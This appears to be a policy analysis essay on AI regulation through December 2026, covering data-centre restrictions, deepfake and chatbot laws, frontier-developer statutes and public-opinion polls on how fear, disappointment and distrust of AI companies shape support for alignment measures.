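Many of these rules are too new to have faced a challenge. Ruddock reports that voters approved charter amendments in all ten Ohio cities and villages where the campaign group Conserve Ohio backed them. A town council can't reverse a charter amendment without another public vote, but a state government can overrule a town. West Virginia cut local zoning powers over data centres in 2025 (Fortune, 2026), although a similar bill failed in New Hampshire. Developers have also sued Saline Township in Michigan and Chatham County in North Carolina to overturn zoning decisions.

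Statewide rules have been harder to enact. MultiState, a firm that tracks legislation, reports that Governor Janet Mills of Maine vetoed a moratorium, though she accepted that one would be "appropriate". Maine's next governor, Hannah Pingree, has called for a pause. According to the think tank CBPP, legislators in at least 25 states introduced bills in 2026 to cut tax subsidies for data centres, but only eight passed one.

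Enforcement may be the weakest point. Indiana's "80/20" law was supposed to make data centres pay most of the cost of serving them, but the head of a consumer group there told Fortune (2025) that the first filing under the law still left other customers paying nearly 40%. Household bills are hard to trace to a single cause, so such a rule can fail without most people noticing. A moratorium is easier to check, because anyone can see whether a building is going up.

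None of these rules regulates AI models. A town can stop a company from building there, but the company can train the same model in another county or country without changing how much it tests the model. Enough restrictions could slow the whole industry, careful and careless companies alike. Stanciuc cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that the states likely to impose them hold about 45% of planned American capacity.

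### Deepfakes, chatbots and children

Laws about harm from AI products have mostly followed cases with identifiable victims. In 2023 a boy at a Texas school used an AI app to make fake nude pictures of Elliston Berry, who was 14, and of other girls. Her family took the case to Senator Ted Cruz, and in April 2025 the House passed the Take It Down Act by 409 votes to 2. The act makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images, real or AI-made, without consent. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, a rule the Federal Trade Commission enforces. Berry's case fits Hirschman's argument closely, because she wasn't a customer who could stop using the app, and a better app would have made the pictures more convincing.

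California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or romance. Companies must have a procedure for users who mention suicide, and must remind children every three hours that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. Megan Garcia campaigned for the law after her 14-year-old son died by suicide in 2024, following months of conversation with a Character.AI chatbot. Her complaint combines both kinds of harm, because the chatbot held her son's attention, as its makers wanted, but failed to get him help.

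Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill on the day he signed SB 243, California's companion chatbot law, saying the stricter bill could have kept children off such chatbots altogether. Colorado passed its own chatbot safety law in 2026, and the state plans to bring its rules into force on 1 January 2027. The US Chamber of Commerce has asked for at least twelve more months after the final rules come out. The Chamber notes in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) that the attorney general has offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust.

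Illinois went further in August 2025 and banned AI from providing therapy. This law comes closest of any in America to being based on principle, since therapists were near the top of Friis and Riley's list of jobs that people find repugnant to automate. But supporters also cited dangerous advice from chatbots, and the state's association of social workers, whose members' work was at stake, backed the ban.

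Other laws require companies to disclose their use of AI. A Quinnipiac University poll found that 76% of Americans think businesses aren't transparent enough about it. California's SB 942 requires the largest providers to mark AI-generated images, video and audio and to offer a free tool for detecting them. The legislature moved its start from January to August 2026, the date AI Law Tracker gives. Since October 2026, Connecticut has required employers to disclose whether AI played a part in mass layoffs, according to *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026). That law informs workers about the danger they fear most, but it doesn't prevent layoffs.

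Disappointment with AI has produced very little new law. Two senators introduced a bill in 2025 that would let callers to customer service lines ask for a human, but Congress has not passed it. One reason may be that existing law already covers many of AI's failures. Judges didn't need a new statute to fine lawyers who cited cases that ChatGPT had invented, and customers can already sue a company that lies about its product. So the lack of new laws doesn't prove that disappointed people lack political influence.

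### Rules for frontier developers

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill would have required frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, to test for catastrophic harms, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire outside auditors. It would also have let the attorney general sue over such harms. Governor Newsom vetoed it that September, arguing that it singled out large models whether or not anyone used them for risky purposes. He then asked a group of experts for advice.

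Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which kept the disclosure requirements but dropped the audits and the shutdown requirement. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks, which are written plans for handling severe risks. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days and protect employees who raise concerns.

New York's RAISE Act followed in December 2025, after Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it closer to California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) reports that the state has opened registration, and that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois brought audits back with SB 315, signed in July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) calls it the first state law to require annual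 independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

It's hard to find a public campaign behind any of these bills. State senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 1047 with the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, and computer scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio argued for it. Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes, two legislators with an interest in technology, sponsored the RAISE Act. The bills were popular in polls, but few voters ranked AI among their top issues at the time. Public opinion probably helped by making it politically safe to vote for them.

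Two governors behaved as though they could lose votes over data centres but not over frontier AI. In California, Newsom vetoed the strongest frontier AI bill in the country, and no visible revolt followed. In Texas, Abbott changed course on data centres within about a year, though that didn't save him. The comparison is loose, since the states differ in many other ways and Newsom wasn't facing re-election.

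That may be changing. Stanciuc reports that 56% of voters in NBC's exit poll said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote for Congress. The question combined the two, so it is unclear how many of these voters were thinking of anything other than a local data centre.

### Colorado and Europe

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 was the most ambitious American law aimed at harm from AI failures. It required companies that use AI in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters to guard against discrimination. Legislators borrowed the idea from colleagues in other states, and Governor Jared Polis signed it with public misgivings. The legislature first postponed the law from February to June 2026. Colorado then repealed it on 14 May 2026 and replaced it with SB 26-189, which is due to start on 1 January 2027, according to LawFuel's *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's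 AI Act* (2026).

Commentators disagree about how much Colorado gave up. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) treats the change as a shift in focus from the technology to its results. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) calls the new law narrower but says it still matters for the systems it covers. The 2024 law failed the first durability check because it never took effect. The new one may not do much better. Mills reports that enforcement is on hold after xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued in April 2026 over the original law. Banks and technology companies pressed the attorney general in October to revise the rules, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*.

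The complaint itself doesn't explain Colorado's retreat, since similar rules in Illinois and California are doing better. Illinois's law against discrimination by AI in employment has been in force since January 2026. It amends the state's Human Rights Act, so an established agency enforces it. California's rules on automated decisions start on the same day as Colorado's and come from a privacy agency that voters created in 2020. Colorado's legislature, by contrast, wrote a broad new set of duties that had few organised defenders, and companies had two years to attack them before they applied to anyone.

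The European Union's AI Act is also taking effect later than planned. Its bans on a few uses, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, have applied since February 2025. The main duties for "high-risk" systems, which include tools for hiring and credit decisions, were due in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a postponement, and the duties now start in December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Companies had argued that the technical standards they needed weren't ready, and European leaders worried about falling behind the United States and China.

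Lawmakers used the same negotiations to add a ban on AI tools that make sexualised pictures of real people. Both the European Parliament and national governments backed the ban after users of xAI's chatbot Grok flooded the social network X with such pictures in early 2026. Duties meant to prevent unfair hiring decisions, by contrast, slipped by more than a year.

### Attempts to override the states

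In 2025 the House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Republican governors and child-safety campaigners were among those who had objected to it.

President Trump tried again with an executive order in December 2025. It set up a team in the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws and criticised Colorado's. It also told officials to draft a proposal for Congress that would override state AI laws, except those on child safety and most of those on data centre construction. The administration seems to have judged that those two complaints were too popular to fight. The order did not exempt laws on frontier developers, though New York was still preparing to enforce its own in November 2026.

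The public wants more regulation but doubts that the federal government can provide it. In February 2026, Pew Research Center found that 67% of Americans had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. The share rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats and fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans. The White House changed hands between the two surveys, so much of this partisan shift probably reflects who is in charge. The share who doubted that companies would develop AI responsibly was 59% in both years.

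Low confidence in regulators may help explain why opponents have done so much through town votes. A resident who votes for a ban on data centres doesn't need to trust a regulator in Washington to carry it out, whereas laws on frontier developers depend on that trust because only specialists can judge whether a company's safety plan is good.

### A response to danger that came from officials

The most forceful American action against an AI model had no public campaign behind it. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict what companies may supply to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, including Claude Fable 5, released three days earlier. Anthropic could offer both again from 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) compares this with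 OpenAI's decision to limit the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An executive order that June had asked companies for up to 30 days' access to their best models before release, and had stated that this was not a licence. The article argues that the result is a licensing system in practice.

Officials imposed the restriction faster than any legislature could have, and lifted it just as easily. The withdrawal changed what a company did, but it lasted 19 days and left no published rule. The Information reported that the administration was still refusing in November to release information about the framework. Outsiders who don't know the test can't tell whether officials are applying it evenly, and no group of voters would notice if officials stopped applying it.

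The companies' latest promises are also voluntary. Trump met technology leaders at the White House on 29 September and said they had signed a "constitution" to police themselves, according to ABC News. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Tech leaders had warned about AI and called for slowing it down before the meeting, so expert alarm probably mattered more here than the data centre campaigns.

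### The record by December 2026

| Complaint | Rule | Survival so far |
|---|---|---|
| Bills, water and noise from data centres | Local bans and zoning limits, a halt to permits in Texas | Most are under a year old; West Virginia has cut local powers, Maine's moratorium was vetoed |
| Fake sexual images | Take It Down Act | Fully in force since May 2026; no serious attempt at repeal |
| Chatbots that harm children | California's SB 243; Colorado's chatbot law | California's in force since January 2026; businesses want Colorado's delayed |
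| AI doing a therapist's work | Illinois ban | In force since August 2025 |
| Not knowing what is AI | California's SB 942; Connecticut's layoff notices | In force since August and October 2026; California's started seven months late |
| Unfair automated decisions | Colorado's AI Act; Illinois's employment law; the EU's high-risk duties | Colorado's repealed before it began; Illinois's in force; the EU's delayed to 2027 and 2028 |
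| Catastrophe from powerful models | SB 53, the RAISE Act, SB 315 | SB 1047 vetoed; SB 53 in force since January 2026; the others begin in 2027, with audits in 2028 |
| Officials' fear of a particular model | Export controls on Anthropic | Lifted after 19 days |
| AI that simply works badly | No major new law | – |

Most of the statutes respond to danger, but so do most of those later rolled back, so the table doesn't show that fear makes a rule last. The cost to companies may matter as much as the concern behind a law. Removing a reported image is cheap for a platform, while checking every hiring tool for bias is expensive and exposes the employer to lawsuits. The surviving frontier AI laws mainly require developers to publish and report information, which several developers were already doing.

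The evidence is also very recent. The oldest federal rule in the table, the criminal part of the Take It Down Act, is about a year and a half old, while the rules on cars, nuclear plants and telephone calls have had decades to show whether they last. Dodd-Frank, which was later weakened, looked solid after a year and a half. Texas's new governor has until the legislative session ends in mid-2027 to turn a campaign promise into law, and Illinois's auditors won't begin work until 2028.

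## How each kind of opposition would affect support for alignment measures

Most American laws on frontier developers passed without much public campaigning, and governors vetoed or softened the strictest versions. Those laws would be more secure if voters cared about them. Whether voters will care depends partly on why they dislike AI, since people who find it disappointing have different reasons for wanting a model tested than people who find it dangerous.

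### Wide agreement, less urgency

In late September 2026, AP-NORC asked a probability sample of 2,140 adults what the government should prioritise in its approach to AI. About eight in ten called keeping AI under human control extremely or very important, and Labow reports similar shares among Democrats and Republicans. Some 64% thought AI was developing too fast, and 8% too slow. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), from the same month, reports that Americans want to slow AI's development but not stop it, and that most worry about models acting on their own to harm people.

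A Quinnipiac University poll in September also asked what AI companies should do. Thirty per cent of respondents wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. Answers to the poll's other questions were just as lopsided.

| Quinnipiac question, September 2026 | One side | Other side |
|---|---|---|
| Could future AI threaten human survival? | 73% very or somewhat concerned | 25% not so concerned or not at all |
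| Should the US set up guardrails for AI? | 91% very or somewhat important | 7% not important |
| Should AI companies have to meet independent safety standards, even if that slows AI down? | 86% support | 9% oppose |
| Do you trust the leaders of AI companies? | 24% a lot or some | 74% not much or not at all |
| Which worries you more? | 52% people using AI to do harm | 33% AI agents acting by themselves |

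At least 44% of the people who weren't concerned about human survival still wanted safety standards. Overall, 86% supported the standards. Even if that included everyone who was concerned and the 2% who gave no opinion on survival, those two groups would account for only 75 points, so the other 11 must have come from the 25% who weren't concerned.

But people can easily tell a pollster that a goal is important without making it a priority. AP-NORC's respondents could call every goal very important, and most of them did so for the economy and the environment as well as for human control. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports a June 2025 survey by the Seismic Foundation, a group that tries to raise public concern about AI. The foundation polled about 2,000 people in each of five countries, including the United States, and they ranked AI below war,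 climate change, mental health and unemployment. AI probably ranks higher in America after a year of fights over data centres, but a voter who is angry about a data centre may have no view on model testing.

Forcing people to choose gives a better idea of their priorities. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a *conjoint experiment* from December 2025, in which 14,239 people in seven countries chose between pairs of invented plans for regulating AI. Each plan put either safety or innovation first, relied on either the government or the companies, and worked either nationally or internationally. Because these features varied at random, comparing how often people picked plans with different features shows how much each feature mattered to them.

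People were 12 points more likely to choose a plan that put safety first, about four times the effect of either other feature. That works out at roughly 56% against 44%, a clear preference but a much narrower margin than Quinnipiac's 86% to 9%. Support for safety looks nearly unanimous when the alternative is vague, but shrinks to a modest majority when people have to weigh it against other things. Americans were among those with the strongest preference for safety. The samples used quotas, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain.

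### Whether fear builds support

The case for fear as an ally of alignment measures has three steps:

1. People who expect AI to harm them want the government to regulate it.
2. The rules they want would help to keep AI doing what people intend.
3. They want those rules enough to put pressure on politicians.

The evidence for step 1 is good. Across the seven countries, Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who saw AI as a high risk were more likely to say it needs regulation. In the conjoint experiment, they also leaned further towards safety, as did people who found AI's effects unpredictable or expected AI to affect them personally. These are correlations, and a general liking for rules could explain some of them. Still, fear of AI very likely increases support for regulating it.

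Step 2 is much weaker. The dangers Americans rate highest are hacking and job losses, and a government could act on either without making any model more obedient. In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, says he pictures self-driving trucks running up and down his motorway day and night. Limits on driverless trucks or generous unemployment pay would help him, but alignment measures would not. They might even bring the trucks sooner, because haulage companies will more readily buy a system they can rely on to do what they ask.

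Rules against hacking overlap more with alignment. Testing whether a model can break into computer networks is the kind of work that alignment measures fund, and a model that can hack is more dangerous if it stops obeying. But a government could also deal with criminals by restricting who may use such a model, which would do nothing about a model that acts on its own. Quinnipiac's respondents worried more about people misusing AI than about AI agents, by 52% to 33%, which suggests they would favor controls on users first.

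Step 3 depends on which danger people have in mind. The Seismic Foundation tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them. Extinction risk did worst in every demographic group. The Social Change Lab found a similar pattern in a randomised trial with 3,467 British adults in March 2026. On its index of willingness to act, environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58 and human extinction 14.

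Trippenbach and colleagues suggest psychological reasons for this: people avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate exponential growth, and have no personal experience to connect to an AI takeover. The 1983 film *The Day After* raised public concern about nuclear war, but Trippenbach and colleagues point out that its viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and many had lived through the Second World War. Online searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero until late August 2025, when newspapers covered suicides linked to chatbots. The Seismic Foundation's message test supports campaigning on everyday harms, which the foundation already favoured, but the British trial makes the result easier to believe.

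People may still learn to fear extinction. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on a talk at Harvard in March 2026 about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among 89 people who answered the same questions before and after the talk, the median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe loss of human power rose from 50% to 70%. Of those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. Among self-described experts, nobody raised it and 20% lowered it. The study has no comparison group, and people who attend such a talk are unusually open to its message. It also measured belief, which seldom leads to action when the campaign issue is extinction.

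### Warnings that sound like advertising

A person who finds chatbots useless may hear a chief executive warn that AI could end civilisation and conclude that he is advertising. She would have no reason to support laws based on his warning, and might oppose them as a favour to his company. If many people reason like this, disappointment reduces support for alignment measures even though it makes people hostile to AI.

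No published survey seems to have tested this argument directly by asking the same people whether they think AI is overhyped and whether they want safety rules. But existing polls do limit how many people it could describe. Only about a fifth of the Americans who had heard of AI told Pew in 2025 that it was overhyped. In September 2026, 25% told Quinnipiac that they weren't concerned about AI threatening human survival, and at least 44% of those still wanted independent safety standards. So at most 14% of adults were unconcerned and didn't want the standards, and some of them must like AI rather than oppose it.

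Distrust of the companies doesn't seem to make most people dismiss the danger either. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies and 73% were concerned about human survival, so at least 47% must have held both views. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, takes a Politico poll from the same month as a sign that most Americans believe the leaders' warnings. But many may have reached the same conclusion from scientists or films instead.

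The argument may apply better to professional critics such as Raji and colleagues, who in 2022 dismissed worry about losing control of AI. Writers who share that view can influence legislators far more than an unhappy customer can. The problem should also shrink as AI improves, because warnings about powerful machines are easier to believe once the machines work. By then, though, legislators may have lost years they could have spent preparing.

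### What distrust of the companies can do

Some people instead expect disappointment to increase support for alignment measures. They think customers who feel cheated by AI companies will stop trusting the companies' claims and want outsiders to check their products. Those outsiders could also check whether the most powerful models are safe.

It is doubtful that distrust makes people want regulation. Lundgren and Tallberg found no significant link between support for regulating AI and trust in either technology firms or government. One reason may be that nearly everyone already supports regulation. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% of respondents backed independent standards, so distrust can't add many supporters. Even if everyone who distrusted the companies' leaders or had no opinion of them backed the standards, at least 42% of those who trusted the leaders must have backed them too. Distrust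 might still affect the form of regulation people want, such as government inspectors instead of company promises, but the published comparisons don't show whether trusting and distrustful people differ on this.

People who distrust companies may distrust government inspectors too. Pew found doubts about regulators, CBS News reported similar doubts in *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately*, and 39% of AP-NORC's respondents trusted neither party to do a good job on AI.

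Some of a disappointed customer's demands would help alignment more than others. In the table below, *liability* means making a company pay for harm its product causes.

| Measure | Use to a disappointed customer | Use for keeping AI under human control |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy tests | Fewer wrong answers | Small, though testers gain skills and access to models |
| Independent audits | A check on what companies promise | A check on whether companies follow their safety plans |
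| Incident reports | A public record of faults | Early warning of dangerous behaviour |
| Liability | Compensation | A reason for care, but no company could pay for a catastrophe |
| Refunds | Money back | None |
| A right to reach a human being | A way past the chatbot | None |

Audits and incident reports serve both purposes well, because an office that collects reports of chatbots inventing court cases could also collect reports of agents ignoring instructions. The customer, however, would probably prefer the two measures at the bottom of the table, and she would stop asking for any of the measures once her chatbot worked.

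### Party division and fear of rivals

Fear of AI could also weaken support for alignment measures, either by making AI safety one party's issue or by persuading people that their country must build powerful AI before its enemies do.

Worry about AI has become more partisan in the United States. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* reported an earlier survey in which the two parties had similar levels of concern. By September 2026, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans considered AI's risks very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that between 2023 and 2026 the share with that worry rose from 42% to 61% among liberals but barely changed among conservatives, from 45% to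 44%.

Party gaps over policy are mostly smaller. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, asked voters about a formal government review of the most advanced models before their release. The Miami Herald's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* reports the results by party. In May, Fox News asked 1,002 registered voters whether the United States should coordinate AI regulation with other countries or act alone (Fox News, *Pope Leo XIV warns Silicon Valley about artificial intelligence regulation*, 2026).

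| View | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| AI's risks are very serious (YouGov) | 53% | 29% |
| AI is developing too fast (Labow) | 76% | 54% |
| Worried about losing a job or hours to AI, among workers (Annenberg Public Policy Center, spring) | 50% | 32% |
| Coordinate AI regulation with other countries (Fox News) | about 60% | about 40% |
| Government should review the most advanced models before release (Miami Herald) | 76% | 64% |
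| Human control should be a high priority (Labow) | about 80% | about 80% |

The parties disagree more about how bad things are than about what to do about it. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) calls partisan differences "negligible", which is too strong given a 12-point gap on reviewing AI models, though a majority of Republicans still wanted the review. The same report found that voters preferred mandatory safety standards to every alternative offered, and that overriding state AI laws was the least popular proposal.

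Conservatives' level of worry also held steady while liberals grew alarmed, which doesn't look like a backlash against warnings, since a backlash would have made conservatives less worried. President Trump's return to office is a likely cause of the divergence, because he opposes slowing AI down and liberals distrust what he promotes. Ortutay and Sanders report that 67% of adults disapprove of his handling of AI. The public trusts the two parties about equally on the issue, but that could change quickly. The national politicians calling loudest for a slowdown are on the left, including Bernie Sanders and Democratic Senator Chris Van Hollen, who wants mandatory safeguards and "a comprehensive testing regime" (quoted in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*, 2026).

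Findings are mixed on whether ideology shapes support for AI rules. Lundgren and Tallberg found that it made no difference across their seven countries, but *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) found that it did in Germany. The paper used a June 2023 telephone survey of 1,506 people to build a *Bayesian network*, a statistical map of which answers depend on which. Support for legal requirements depended heavily on the party people meant to vote for and on whether they thought the planned European rules were strict enough. Views were more ideological among people who saw AI mainly as a risk than among those who saw it mainly as an opportunity. If that holds elsewhere, frightening people about AI could make their opinions on regulation follow party lines more closely.

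Fear of rivals has better evidence behind it, though the effect is small. *Beyond Killer Robots*, by Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, reports a January 2026 survey of 9,000 people in nine countries. People who saw more risk in AI were more willing to let armies use it, the opposite of what the researchers had publicly predicted before collecting the data. Among people with similar views on AI's benefits and on the use of force, each extra point on a seven-point scale of perceived risk went with 0.10 points more support for military AI, also on a seven-point scale. People at the top of the risk scale would therefore score about 0.6 points higher than people at the bottom. Perceived benefit mattered more than four times as much.

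The result held even for the least popular use in the survey, a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. People who objected on principle to machines making life-and-death decisions were less likely to accept it, but people who thought AI was risky were more likely to. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some respondents see AI as powerful and expect other countries to use it, so an army without it looks vulnerable. Others may have scored high on risk just because they think AI matters. A single survey taken at one point in time can't show which explanation is right.

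People can support both military AI and alignment measures, since an army has every reason to want weapons that obey. The two conflict when the measures slow development down. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a December 2025 Fox News poll in which about eight in ten voters preferred a careful approach and two in ten preferred moving fast to stay ahead of countries like China. Slightly fewer than half of AP-NORC's respondents gave high priority to competing with China. So the argument from rivalry persuades a minority of the public, but the president gives China as his reason for not slowing down. The argument may matter most for treaties. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, people in five countries preferred international regulation of AI to national regulation. The exceptions were China, where people preferred national rules, and the United States, where they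 had no clear preference.

### Do extinction warnings crowd out present harms?

Critics of the AI safety movement often say that talk of extinction distracts the public from current harms, such as biased software and deepfakes. If they are right, people worried about these harms have good reason to stay away from people worried about future AI, and the two groups can't easily work together.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the claim in its title in three online experiments in 2024, with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Each participant saw either five news headlines on one theme (catastrophic risks, present harms or AI's benefits) or no headlines. They then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter.

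The headlines about catastrophe raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause one by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but they didn't consistently lower concern about present harms. In one experiment, people who read them rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference just short of statistical significance after correcting for multiple tests. The drop did not appear in the larger experiment that followed. In every group, people thought present harms were more likely than catastrophe.

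Five headlines are little exposure compared with years of news coverage, and the volunteers came from an online panel. One of the experiments measured support for AI policies, but the article doesn't report whether the headlines changed it. Still, if warnings about extinction displaced other worries, some sign of that should have appeared among 10,800 people. *worries about ai are usually complements not substitutes* generalises the result, arguing that somebody who starts worrying about one danger from AI usually becomes more open to worrying about the others.

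Distraction could still happen in institutions, where money and time are limited. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments do not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. If a legislature uses its one AI bill of the year on biological weapons, it will not pass one on hiring software that year, whatever its voters worry about.

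Another version of the complaint is that warnings help the industry by increasing hype and investment. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) goes through each step of this argument and rejects it, offering the simpler explanation that ChatGPT's success both attracted the investment and made people worry about where AI was heading. But it accepts that executives can distract from present harms when they resist regulation and offer to regulate themselves.

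### Whether safety advocates should join the backlash

People who campaign against catastrophic risks from AI disagree about whether to ally with the larger number of people who are angry about jobs, children and data centres. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes the dispute and argues for an alliance. A protest outside Anthropic's San Francisco office in March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, carrying signs that few passers-by would have understood. Meanwhile, Leading the Future, a network of political funds backed by the AI industry, reported raising more than $75 million.

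Alex McCoy, who builds coalitions on the left for the advocacy group Humans First, thinks the safety movement can never match that money alone. He argues that Congress will pass some AI legislation and that the organised groups that turn up will shape it. He sees layoffs and surveillance as results of the same problem that worries safety researchers, a few unaccountable companies gathering enormous power. John Sherman, president of the AI Risk Network, fears extinction above all but says campaigners must "take side roads to get to the destination".

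Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, expects a movement that takes up every complaint about AI to drop extinction when the time comes to write a law. He also doubts that the causes that draw crowds, such as data centre moratoriums, make good policy. He thinks the movement's best assets are the credibility of its experts and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run popular campaign could wreck both. Sherman's career shows the risk to credibility. The Center for AI Safety hired him to run its public engagement and parted ways with him about two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he had talked of burning down the AI labs. He said he regretted the wording and had meant that the public would want to shut AI development down.

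The laws passed so far offer some evidence for both sides. Leicht can point out that the laws on frontier developers were won by experts and a few legislators rather than by public pressure. McCoy can reply that the Trump administration did not offer to exempt those laws from its override, but made exceptions for causes backed by angry voters.

The evidence on motives suggests a narrower alliance than McCoy's. Parents worried about companion chatbots and workers worried about hacking both want someone outside the company to test a model before its release, which is an alignment measure. People who mainly want a data centre gone or a chatbot replaced by a person can get that without anyone testing a model. They may help win a vote, but they have no reason to defend a testing agency five years later.

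### Three voters and one testing law

A hypothetical bill would require companies to give government testers their most capable models before release. The testers would check whether a model could help somebody make a biological weapon or break into computer networks, and whether it could escape human control. If a model failed, the company couldn't release it until it fixed the problem. Much the same idea won 68% support in the AI Policy Institute's poll. Three hypothetical voters who dislike AI might each support the bill for a different reason.

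Dana is disappointed with AI because her insurer's chatbot keeps giving her wrong information about her cover. She likes the bill at first because she thinks companies release unfinished products. Then she learns that the testers won't check whether answers are right, and that the bill doesn't apply to the older, cheaper model her insurer uses. She starts to suspect that "too dangerous to release" is a sales slogan. She won't campaign against the bill or change her vote over it, and she would forget about it if the chatbot improved.

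Frank fears AI, and his view of the bill depends on why. If he worries about criminals hacking his hospital, the bill does what he wants, and he'll want testers to have the power to block a release. If he fears that an AI system might get out of control, he should ask why testing starts only shortly before release, since a company can run a dangerous model on its own computers for months before selling it. If he fears for his job as a bookkeeper, the bill would only delay the software that threatens it, and a government certificate might encourage his employer to buy that software. If he fears China, he may support the tests only as long as they don't slow American companies.

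Miriam objects on principle to machines counseling the bereaved, however well they do it. The testers never consider whether machines should do this, and she worries that a pass will look like official permission. She might still vote for the bill because it slows the industry, but she would turn against it if the final version overrode stricter state laws, such as the Illinois ban on AI therapy.

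| Change | Dana (disappointed) | Frank (afraid of hackers) | Miriam (opposed on principle) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bill also requires accuracy tests | Supports it more | Little change | Little change |
| Congress adds a clause overriding stricter state laws | Little change | May accept it to get the tests | Opposes the bill |
| AI becomes much more reliable | Loses interest | Supports it more, as hackers gain better tools | No change |
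| Ten years pass without a serious accident | Has forgotten the bill | Worries less | No change |
| A company asks for an exemption to keep up with China | Suspicious of the company | Torn | Opposes the exemption |

Frank is the law's most natural supporter, but if it works, he will have fewer accidents to worry about and his support could fade. Miriam's support would last longer, though she would drop the law at once for an outright ban. Adding accuracy tests would win Dana's support, but it would also require a larger testing agency and give many more companies a reason to fight the law.
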